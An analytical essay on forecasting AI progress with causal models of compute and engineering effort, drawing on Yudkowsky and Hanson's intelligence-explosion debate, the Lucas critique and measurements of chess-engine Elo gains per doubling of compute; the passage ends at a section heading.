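# Modelling AI capability as a function of computing power and engineering effort

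## The proposal and the terms it uses

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often start from a performance curve, a plot of measured capability against calendar time, such as the ratings of the best chess programs year by year. The forecaster fits a line to the past data and extends it. A microfoundational model starts with the causes of the improvement and derives the curve from them. For software, the obvious causes are the computing power (compute, for short) that runs the program, the work that engineers have put into its design, and how able those engineers are. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that people who argue about the future of AI should build microfoundational models.

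He cared because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would happen depends on how much further improvement each improvement in the designer produces.

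A common reply to Good is that self-improvement would achieve very little and fade out after a few rounds, because most search problems grow exponentially, so exponentially more hardware and programming effort should yield only linear gains. Yudkowsky looked for observations that bear on this and compiled a list, but they support different conclusions.

### The observations

Chess appears to support the sceptic. As a fixed chess program gets exponentially more compute, the depth to which it can search the tree of possible moves grows linearly, and its rating seems to grow linearly too.

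Chips look bad for him. Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors, but the processors' power also grew exponentially, and with a shorter doubling time than the spending. World economic output has grown roughly exponentially as well, faster than population. Human evolution shows no sign of exponentially rising cost either: the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (This last item is soft. Somebody had to choose the milestones, and Yudkowsky himself raises the worry that *Homo erectus* has its own name because it is distant in time, rather than because of any prior measure of its cognitive ability.)

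The evidence from science is also unclear. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, yet total-factor productivity growth in the United States fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards, according to figures Yudkowsky takes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Total-factor productivity growth is the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

Yudkowsky rejects picking the case from this list that most resembles one's own idea of AI and calling it the precedent. He also rejects predicting AI's curve by counting how often each kind of curve occurs in history, as though it were a random draw from the same set. Most of these processes behaved quite regularly, which suggests that each curve reflects the mechanics of its own process. Since all the facts are true together, he concludes that they must describe different parts of one "multivariate growth function".

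The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute, because true facts cannot contradict each other. The second half is less certain, because a function that covers chess programs, chip factories and hominid brains might exist but be far too complicated to forecast with. The 2013 report does not provide such a function.

### The schematic function

What it does supply is a worked suggestion about chess. Treat the strength of a chess program as depending on two things, the hardware it runs on and the total hours that engineers have put into its algorithms. Then describe the engineers as well, by an intelligence or "optimization power" that differs from a chimpanzee's and from that of natural selection. Yudkowsky left this in words. As a schema it comes to:

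capability = f(compute, accumulated design work)

accumulated design work = g(number of designers, time, ability)

or, in symbols, P = f(C, D) and D = g(N, T, Q).

These terms let us identify which inputs changed in each observation. For the fixed chess program, only C changed. Yudkowsky also compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, running on a desktop processor. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second; Deep Rybka 3 had 3,202 on 2.4 billion. C fell by a factor of about five, D rose, and P rose by some 500 points. At Intel, N and T grew while the engineers' native ability stayed about the same, although they had ever better computers. The great difference between evolution and engineering is in Q. On Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that confers a 3% fitness advantage needs 768 generations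 to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interoperating parts in a day.

The proposal can be tested only once each symbol has a measure. C is the easiest to measure. It is the number of operations a program can perform per move, which is processor speed multiplied by thinking time. A chess project also uses compute for test games between versions and, in newer engines, for training the neural network that evaluates positions. That compute helps to produce the design, so it belongs with D or in a separate input. Including it in C would attribute gains from research to faster hardware for running the program.

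D has no natural unit. Hours of work, money and the number of tested changes are all proxies, and the form of g matters as much as the choice of proxy. The simplest form, N × T × Q, treats a hundred people working for one year as equal to ten people working for ten years. Yudkowsky thinks this is wrong, and that working time scales better than headcount. Readers of *New report*, his online announcement of the paper, discussed settling the question with chess, by rating teams of players against individuals. One reader guessed that returns are close to linear for teams of up to five, but become dismal somewhere before a team reaches a hundred or a thousand. The law of idea production, an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, describes how hours of work turn into better programs.

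Q, the designers' ability, is the weakest term in the model. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, across many kinds of problem and without wasting computation. He grants that the size of the target does not correspond very directly to most things that historians can observe. A modeller who infers Q from how fast programs improved can fit any history, by attributing all unexplained speed or slowness to ability. The modeller therefore has to estimate Q from other evidence, such as a comparison in which the hours and hardware stay the same and only the designers change.

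### Elo ratings

For P, chess has the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. The scale ties the difference between two players' ratings to an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, write the expected score of player i against player j as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

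For a player rated 100 points above the opponent, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so E = 1/1.562, or about 0.64. The international chess federation (FIDE) uses a lookup table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to that table. The table in the current regulations, FIDE (2023), also gives .64 for differences of 99 to 106 points. An expected score of 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

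After each game the rating moves by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the score the formula predicts, and K is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. A player who does better than predicted gains points until the predictions match their results.

Berg (2020) explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. The scale is therefore logarithmic in the odds, which somewhat weakens the sceptic's best example. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of compute adds 60 points. Four times the compute then adds 120 points, which doubles the odds against a fixed opponent, since 10^(120/400) is about 2. The return on compute is thus logarithmic in rating points but follows a power law in odds, which grow as the square root of compute.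 Both descriptions fit the same program and the same games, and nothing in chess makes either scale the true one. The pattern of "exponential investment, linear gain" in a chart of Elo ratings therefore comes partly from the choice of units.

A second limitation, more troublesome for long histories, is that only differences between ratings carry information. Adding 100 points to every player's rating leaves every expected score the same, so ratings can stay flat while the whole field improves. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found what looks like a case of this among human players. Stockfish 12, the first version of that free chess engine to evaluate positions with a neural network, came out in September 2020. In 3.9 million classical games from before and after, the share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%. Stronger players draw more, so one would expect this if everyone had improved. Yet the median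 rating barely moved (1951 before the pandemic, 1928 after it). Judged by how often games ended in draws, a rating of 2000 in the later period matched one of 2144 in the earlier. The data don't record who used an engine or how, so the cause is inferred from the timing.

To compare chess programs over time, testers can keep an old version on stated hardware and play new ones against it. Comparisons without such a link are unreliable. By the rating formula, Deep Rybka 3's 500-point lead gives it an expected score of about 95% against Deep Blue, but only if both ratings come from one pool of players, or from pools that have played each other enough to align their scales.

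Draws make Elo ratings harder to interpret at the top of the scale. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900, Berg found that evenly matched engines drew between 46% and 84% of the time, with stronger engines drawing more often. He also found that the stronger engine tends to score better than the formula predicts, whereas among humans the weaker player does. A one-point Elo difference between engines is therefore not quite equivalent to one between people. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that the Elo-based system used in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, struggled to produce informative rating changes from so many draws. If engines get close to perfect play, a good deal of design work could raise their ratings by very few points.

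### Growth regimes and their causes

A growth regime is the shape of a growth path over some period. Most of the debate concerns four shapes, which are easiest to tell apart by how long each doubling takes. Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time since the start, and a, c, g and k are positive constants.

| Regime | Rule | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = ct | As long as all the time so far |
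| Power-law | y = ct^k | A fixed fraction or multiple of the time so far |
| Exponential | dy/dt = gy | Always the same |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = ay² | Half as long as the doubling before it |

Under the hyperbolic rule, each doubling of y takes less time than the one before, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity does that, so a hyperbolic path can only describe a period before some limit slows growth.

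The name of the regime depends on what goes on the horizontal axis. Informal arguments often switch between axes, whereas writing a formula requires the author to state which one is meant. Intel's chips improved exponentially over time, but as a function of Intel's investment they followed a power law. If chip power doubles every *a* years and investment every *b* years, then power grows as investment raised to *b/a*, and the exponent is above 1 because chip power doubled faster. A similar ambiguity affects the complaint, which Yudkowsky half endorses, that exponentially growing investment in science yields a constant amount of progress per year. He calls these returns "sublogarithmic", which is correct if each year's progress is compared with that year's investment, but total progress grows as an ordinary logarithm of total investment.

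One causal function can also produce several regimes, depending on how its inputs change. If a program gains a fixed number of rating points per doubling of compute, and compute doubles every two years, its rating rises linearly over time. If neither the compute nor the code changes, the rating stays constant.

A performance curve doesn't show how much of a program's progress came from faster processors and how much from its engineers. If a program's rating rose by 500 points in ten years, the curve would look the same whether processors or engineers were responsible for the whole rise, and extending it would give the same forecast. But if processors then stopped getting faster, progress would stop if they had caused the rise and continue if the engineers had. If the engineers left instead, the reverse would be true. Good's argument involves a change in the engineers themselves, so the Lucas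 critique, a warning from economics about fitted relationships that break when behaviour changes, applies to it directly.

The extra causes add free parameters. A straight line through a chart has two, while f and g together can have many, most of them attached to quantities that nobody recorded at the time. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that there is a lot of room for things to go wrong. His three-step testing procedure asks each side to write down the curves it considers possible and say which of them history has already ruled out, rather than look for a single best-fitting curve. He expected the exercise to yield mostly yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions.

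## Why a fitted trend may fail when the researchers change

The best-known example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study showing that wages in the United Kingdom rose faster when unemployment was low, based on data from 1861 to 1957. By the early 1970s the major statistical models of the economy included some version of this relation. Economists who ran simulations on these models concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations give no useful information about a policy's effects, however well the same models forecast the next few quarters.

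### How the Phillips curve shifts

His explanation starts from what producers can see. Each producer knows the price of their own product but not the general price level. If the price goes up, demand for that product may have risen, which is a reason to make more of it, or all prices may be rising together, which is not. Producers can't tell which has happened, so they respond a little to any rise beyond the inflation they expected. In simplified form,

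output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that b is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. A statistician who plots many such years finds a stable line, output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1. Extending the line to 6% inflation gives output 2% above trend. But if the government holds inflation at 6% permanently, producers come to expect 6%, and output returns to trend. The −1 in the fitted line was −0.5 × expected inflation, which nobody could have seen in the data because expected inflation had never changed.

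The slope, b, can also change. Where the general price level varies a lot, producers infer less from a rise in their own price, so b is smaller.

Mistakes of this kind can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much investment a tax credit for new equipment would bring about, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. If firms expect the government to withdraw it soon, they hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas reworked the estimate using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for depreciation and the cost of capital. He found that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five has about 4.5 times the effect they calculated, though he thought the true figure was probably somewhat lower because of delays in investment.

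To predict what happens after a change, a forecaster therefore needs quantities that the change does not affect. In the Phillips example, these are producers' willingness to shift work from one year to another and how they form expectations, not the fitted line.

The evidence on how far a curve moves in practice is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined annual data for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found two major shifts in the wage equations, one when countries abandoned the classical gold standard in 1914 and one when the Bretton Woods gold-dollar standard collapsed in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the American economy after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker turned sharply against inflation. He found little evidence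 of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, so the old curve would have remained usable for about two years. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change.

### Moore's law and its engineers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which Yudkowsky takes to be 18 months. When he first met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for long-range technology forecasts, he asked about a chart in which Kurzweil had extended the law far into the future. The chart marked the dates when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the trend should keep its old pace once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that such minds were exactly what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that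 chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds got better at improving them. (This was in 2001, and he was answering on the spot. Yudkowsky doesn't treat it as his settled view.)

The objection has the same form as Lucas's. Chips got better because engineers worked on them, and the engineers' brains ran at the same speed throughout the period of the data. So the 18-month doubling time resembles the −1 in the inflation example, a constant that depends on something that never varied. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky listed three ways to read the same chart. Computing power might be a function of calendar time, of investment in factories and research, or of the effort of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the past, and their forecasts differ only if investment or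 the researchers change. He admitted that the third reading is hard to verify, since nobody has observed less capable minds, such as chimpanzees, attempting chip research.

In Lucas's case, producers change their behaviour because their expectations change, whereas a faster chip engineer just gets more done in a year. We can therefore learn little about chips from the evidence on Phillips curves, but the logical point about fitted constants still applies.

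Yudkowsky gives an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he considers it physically possible for thought to run at least a million times faster. Researchers at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It's hard to believe they would still need the full 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, but they might need much of that time if most of the work consists of building factories and waiting for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

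### The 36-month calculation

Suppose that computing speed doubles after every 18 months of work by researchers at today's speed, and that the researchers themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work takes 9 months by the calendar. The one after that takes 4.5 months, and so on:

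18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months

After ten doublings, 35.96 months have passed and the chips are 1,024 times as fast. In the model, speed becomes infinite at month 36.

This version makes the researchers wait for a full doubling before they upgrade. If they always run on the newest chips, the sum becomes a differential equation. Let t be calendar time in months, τ the researchers' own time, and s the speed of chips relative to the start. Moore's law in researcher time is

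s = 2^(τ/18) = e^(kτ), where k = ln 2 / 18 ≈ 0.0385 per month

Researchers on chips of speed s live through s months of their own time per calendar month, so

dτ/dt = s = e^(kτ)

Moving e^(kτ) to the left-hand side and integrating from τ = 0 at t = 0 gives (1 − e^(−kτ))/k = t, and therefore

s = 1 / (1 − kt)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/k = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky writes the same equation as y′ = e^y, where y is the researchers' time, in units that make k equal to 1. Written in terms of speed alone, the equation is the hyperbolic rule, ds/dt = ks². The first doubling now takes 13 months instead of 18, because the researchers speed up during it.

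Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same 18 months of researcher time, however advanced the chips already are. The result depends entirely on this assumption. We can see this by returning to the stepwise version and letting the researcher time needed for a doubling grow by a fixed factor each time.

| Researcher time needed per doubling | Calendar months for the first four doublings | Outcome |
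|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | Infinite at 36 months |
| Grows 1.5 times with each doubling | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | Infinite at 72 months |
| Doubles with each doubling | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Ordinary Moore's law |
| Grows 2.5 times with each doubling | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | Progress slows down |

Kurzweil's suggestion corresponds to the case where the required researcher time doubles. This is possible, but only if difficulty rises exactly as fast as the researchers' speed, and he gave no reason why it should. In models of AI research, the dividing line is where returns to research effort, r, equal 1. Yudkowsky argues that any difficulty curve mild enough to fit the history of chips would produce an explosion. Other growth histories can help test this claim.

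The constant-difficulty case looks too optimistic even as a description of the past. Intel needed exponentially more researcher-hours to keep its doublings on schedule, so 18 months of work by a fixed team would not have been enough. The calculation also assumes that newer chips make a mind think faster. Yudkowsky himself reports that serial processor speed, the rate at which a processor performs one step after another, stopped growing on trend in 2004, while the number of transistors per square centimetre stayed on trend. Extra transistors can run more researchers side by side, but they make a single researcher faster only if that researcher's thinking can be split into parts that run at the same time.

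He defends only the weaker claim that researchers who run on their own chips should make progress well above the old trend, not the figure of 36 months or even the hyperbolic shape. The table supports this claim as long as the necessary researcher time grows by clearly less than a factor of two per doubling. He doesn't think the scenario matters much in practice, since he expects better algorithms to contribute more than faster hardware.

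### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, distrusted this way of forecasting. He favoured what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts a case from the results of similar past cases, over the inside view, which works from the details of the case itself.

Experiments give the outside view good support. *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes one in which people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first described where, when and how they would do it expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning had made the forecasts worse. In another, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before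 the deadline but finished it one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

Hanson based his outside view of AI on past transitions to faster growth. He counted four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes at length, he inferred from their statistics that another transition was perhaps overdue, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* also presents history as a series of abrupt transitions. His outside view therefore pointed to abrupt change, and he mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would cause the next jump and whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind.

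Hanson also objected to terms such as "optimization power" and "difficulty" because nobody had tested them. He argued that abstractions are easy to invent, and that almost any of them can sound convincing when applied to a distant future where no data can contradict it. He thought a new abstraction should first prove useful on matters we know well. In *Vet Abstractions*, he later called the failure to test abstractions this way his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, and recommended checking abstract claims against examples and against other abstractions that cover the same ground.

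Hanson made a related complaint about the explosive models in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined a start-up that analyses many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either slow or spectacular growth. It tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of the spectacular case makes the company a bargain. Investors should refuse, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions, whatever share of the models predicts such a return. Similarly, he thought that being able to write down an equation that goes to infinity is hardly evidence that anything will follow it. I think this is right about y′ = e^y taken alone, and it is why measurements of difficulty matter so much.

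### Different reference classes, different answers

Yudkowsky replied that people who take the outside view pick different reference classes and so reach different answers, a game he calls "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compared the arrival of smarter machines with the recent history of Moore's law and expected a smooth continuation. Hanson compared it with farming and industry and expected a jump in growth. A participant in an online discussion put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", gave that class a success rate of 0%, and expected nothing to happen. Yudkowsky writes in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the switch from evolution to human design, and would conclude that forecasts of business as usual are hopelessly conservative.

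The student's essay is an easy case because the next essay resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other. AI may differ from farming and industry more than those differ from each other. Hanson's list also has only four transitions, which is little evidence for a range as narrow as a week to a month.

Yudkowsky concedes that people also disagree about which causal model is the obvious one, but says that he at least knows how to examine proposed causes and check them against evidence. Hanson, in a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and asked how well grounded the abstractions are at each point. That seems a better question than which label a forecast deserves, especially since people define the labels differently. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, relayed a review by the psychologists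 Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that counts extrapolating trends as part of the inside view. By that definition, extending Moore's law is an inside view, as is Yudkowsky's calculation.

One exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to apply Hanson's own standard. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would have gone on just as it did if the computers of 1970 could have run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson pointed to a 1998 paper of his, which used a standard model where productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the paper left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson answered that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. This treats speed and headcount as interchangeable, and Yudkowsky denied that they are. Economists had tested the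 abstraction on human workforces, where thinking speed hardly varies. Hanson then allowed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

### The record of microfounded models in economics

Economists responded to Lucas by building models from the decisions of households and firms, hoping that preferences and technology would not change when policy did. These parameters can still change for other reasons. Lucas noted in a footnote that technological change shifts the relation between inputs and output, and that these shifts are probably well described by a random walk, in which each step is unpredictable from the steps before. This complicates models of chips or AI, because the difficulty of the next improvement is a fact about technology. Faster researchers don't alter that difficulty, so it is the right kind of quantity to base a model on, but it may still change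 over time.

Microfoundations have not reliably produced better forecasts either. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak (2010) tested a standard dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which has microfoundations. It forecast inflation and output growth very poorly, but statistical models and expert judgement did equally poorly. They warned against judging the models by this result alone, because the economy was unusually stable in those years and successful monetary policy leaves little movement in inflation to predict.

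Lucas did not promise better short-term forecasts. He thought the existing models forecast well because forecasters kept adjusting them. Forecasters re-estimated the equations, made little use of data from before 1947, and shifted a line up or down when its recent errors were all in the same direction. These adjustments work as long as the underlying relations change slowly.

### When to use the trend and when to use the causes

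The same repairs work for chips if researchers speed up only a little. Suppose new tools make every researcher 10% faster and nothing else changes. The doubling time falls from 18 months to 16.4, and after a year and a half chips are 2.14 times as fast instead of twice as fast. A forecaster who refits the trend every year will lose very little accuracy, and will probably do better than someone using a causal model with guessed parameters. But if researchers become ten times faster, the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, and a trend refitted once a year is out of date almost as soon as it is finished.

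The fitted trend should predict better than a causal model over short periods, and over longer ones if the researchers, their numbers and their tools keep changing much as they did in the past. It can also predict better by luck after a large change, if difficulty rises at the same time. A causal model should predict better when an input moves well outside its historical range, if someone has measured how output responds to that input. Without that measurement, the model may give the direction of the change but not its size. The 36-month calculation has this limitation because the history of Moore's law includes no researchers who ran at different speeds.

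Chess programs can provide some of the missing measurements. Testers can run the same program on faster and slower hardware, or different versions of a program on the same hardware, and count the wins. This also partly meets Hanson's demand that new abstractions be shown to work where data are plentiful.

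## How performance depends on computing power when the program stays the same

A chess engine is the part of a chess program that picks the moves. Chess is one of the few fields where people have repeatedly measured how the same program performs across a wide range of compute.

### How far ahead an engine can look

An engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. Each move by one side is called a ply. When the engine stops looking ahead, it uses a formula or a neural network to score the positions it has reached. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the engine and that it will choose the best move on its own turns.

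White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 lines after two plies. In the middle of a game a player often has about 35 moves, so a full search of six plies would cover 35^6, or 1.8 billion, lines. Engines avoid most of this work. Once the engine sees that a move loses a piece, it doesn't need to know whether the move might also lose something worse. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, cuts the number of moves per ply to about 6 if the engine examines good moves first. The number left after all such shortcuts is the effective branching factor, b. For a search of d plies,

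positions searched = b^d, so d = log(positions searched) / log(b)

With b = 6, searching a million positions reaches a depth of 6/0.778 = 7.7 plies. Ten million positions reach 9.0 plies, and a hundred million reach 10.3. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.3 plies, and each doubling adds 0.39. With b = 2, each doubling would add a full ply.

In modern engines, b falls as the search gets deeper. The Stockfish project's wiki page *Useful data* lists how many positions each version needed to reach each depth from the starting position. Stockfish 17 needed 631,058 positions to reach 20 plies and 6,276,969 to reach 30, so b is 1.95 at 20 plies and 1.69 at 30. The last ten plies increased the number of positions only about tenfold. The engine also searches those plies less thoroughly than a full search would, because it follows promising lines beyond the stated depth and drops others well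 before it.

### Early tests of depth against rating

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, ran the first such test in 1982. He had Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less, at depths from 3 to 8 plies, and each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points. If each ply multiplied the compute needed by 5.5, a common assumption at the time, doubling the compute added 0.41 plies, or about 100 points. Later tests on Belle and four other programs gave between 195 and 232 points per ply. The gain per ply didn't clearly shrink at greater depths in any of these tests, although almost everybody had expected it to.

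Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, concluded that the tests had been too small to be conclusive. Thompson played 20 games per match. If the version that searches deeper scores 75% in such a match, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for its true score is then 56% to 94%, equivalent to a lead of 42 to 478 Elo points. With the same score over 1,000 games, the interval for the lead narrows to 167 to 217 points.

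Heinz then had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself, with at least 1,050 in every match and depths of up to 12 plies. This time the gain from searching deeper did shrink, with 95% confidence. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them better than Heinz's analysis suggested.

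### Elo per doubling at low, middle and high compute

The forum author hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, covered a much wider range. He took Stockfish 8 and played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then played that copy against one with a quarter, and so on for twelve halvings. The fastest version searched 17.5 million positions per move and had a rating of 3302. The slowest searched 4,300 and came out at 1903, about the level of a good club player. Averaged over four doublings at a time, his results are:

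| Positions searched per move | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 24 |

The gains measured for single steps are much less reliable than these averages. The matches at the top levels had only about 100 games, so the 14 points he measured for the last doubling could easily have been 0 or 40. At lower levels he played 1,000 games per match, and the gains still varied widely from step to step (175 points, then 86, then 277).

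The gains from doubling the thinking time shrink more smoothly for another engine, Komodo 9.3. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, fastgm started with ten seconds per side and doubled the time eight times. Each match had 3,000 games, with each side playing both colours in 1,500 openings. The eight doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points, according to the thread's cumulative totals.

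Chess programmers often quote a rule that each doubling of speed adds 50 to 70 Elo points. In *Elo versus speed*, the programmer Osterlund believes the rule goes back to a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. On the Komodo ladder, the gain per doubling passes through that range only near the end. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, replied to Osterlund that the rule still holds at some time control between blitz and two hours for 40 moves, but that programs now search vastly deeper at that time control than they did in 1991.

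A participant in another thread, *Elo points gain from doubling time*, summarised Komodo's results in a formula: doubling the time per move adds 100 × t^(−0.15) Elo points, where t is the seconds per move. This gives 94 points at 1.5 seconds, 67 at 15 seconds and 46 at tournament speed. Under this formula, each doubling adds about 10% less than the one before, so the total gain is finite, and unlimited compute would add only about 470 points from tournament speed. The formula is based on a narrow range of speeds, though, so this total is only a rough guide.

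The gain from extra compute also depends on whether it comes from more time or more processor cores. In 1,000-game matches reported on the Stockfish wiki, eight times the thinking time gained the chess engine 218 Elo points, while eight cores for the original time gained it 179. Poor coordination between the cores wastes some of their work.

The gain from extra compute also depends on the program's design. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish with a fixed number of positions per move and found an S-shaped curve of rating against the logarithm of compute. At the curve's steepest point, doubling compute added 100 Elo points for version 1.3.1 and 319 for version 16. A model therefore can't just add separate Elo gains for compute and design.

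### Why the gain shrinks

Much of the shrinkage comes from draws. In *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11* (mmt, 2020), the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero played a copy of itself that had half the time. The version with more time won 158 games, lost 16 and drew 826. Ignoring draws, it won about ten times as often as it lost, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. With draws included, the lead was 49 points.

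The opponent also gets stronger at each step of a ladder. A deeper search wins by exploiting mistakes, and a strong opponent makes few. Kominek estimates that once a pair of engines makes only about one mistake per thousand moves, nearly all their games end in draws. He adds that this happens because chess games are short. If games lasted a million moves, there would be room for many more rating classes at the top.

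This raises the question of whether the extra compute really achieves less or whether Elo just stops registering what it achieves. Data on the Stockfish wiki help to answer it. In matches of about 72,000 games, Stockfish 17 always had 60 seconds plus a small increment per move, while Stockfish 14 had the same time, four times as much or eight times as much. The engines played each opening twice with colours reversed. The wiki calculates an alternative measure from these pairs, which ignores every pair that ended level and takes the logarithm of the ratio between pairs won and pairs lost, with a double win counting twice. Its points are not Elo points. For balanced openings, the lead of Stockfish 17 was:

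| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead in Elo | Lead with level pairs ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72 | 205 |
| 4 times | 19 | 100 |
| 8 times | 7 | 48 |

The first two doublings of computing power added an average of 26 Elo points each, and the third added only 12. On the other measure, the first two added an average of 52 points each and the third added 53, so returns did not diminish. However, when the testers used openings that give one side an advantage, the gain on that measure fell from 61 points per doubling to 48. Draws therefore explain much of the decline in Elo gains in these matches, but probably not all of it.

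More search also fails to correct some errors of judgement. In the *Elo versus speed* thread, the programmer of the chess engine Diep recalled that a rival engine, Jonny, ran on more than 800 cores at the 2011 world championship and looked 40 plies ahead. By the rule of 70 points per doubling, the extra cores should have made Jonny 630 points stronger than on a single core. It still lost a game by castling on the wrong side, a mistake Diep's programmer had fixed in his own engine years earlier by changing how it scores positions.

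### Why matches between copies exaggerate

Most of these figures come from matches between two copies of the same engine, one with more time than the other, and programmers have long suspected that this inflates the figures. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, so the one with more time finds nearly everything the other finds, and more. A different engine may evaluate a position differently and win in ways that neither copy would find at any search depth.

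Osterlund ran a tournament that lets us check whether matches between two versions of the same engine inflate the gain from extra speed. Stockfish, Crafty and his own engine, Texel, each played at three speeds, each double the last, which gives six doublings in all. Every pair of entrants played 416 games, for a total of 14,976. The average gain from a doubling was 160 points when an engine played its own slower version, and 140 when we compare how the two versions did against the other engines. The direct match gave the larger figure in five of the six cases. Each match has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the size of the inflation is uncertain, but about 15% fits these games.

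Testing a program against its own older version can be much more misleading when the change affects more than speed. Diep's author once tried a shortcut that skipped some moves near the end of each line, which let the chess engine search two plies deeper. The new version beat the old one, but against other engines the old version scored about 20 percentage points higher.

Kai Laskos, a regular in the *Doubling of time control* thread, eventually withdrew his general statements about Elo per doubling because the answer depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula handles draws. He added that a perfect player might not have the highest rating. It would never lose, but an imperfect engine that sets traps could win more games against weak opponents. A figure in Elo per doubling should therefore be reported with its test conditions.

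### Felten's argument and the choice of units

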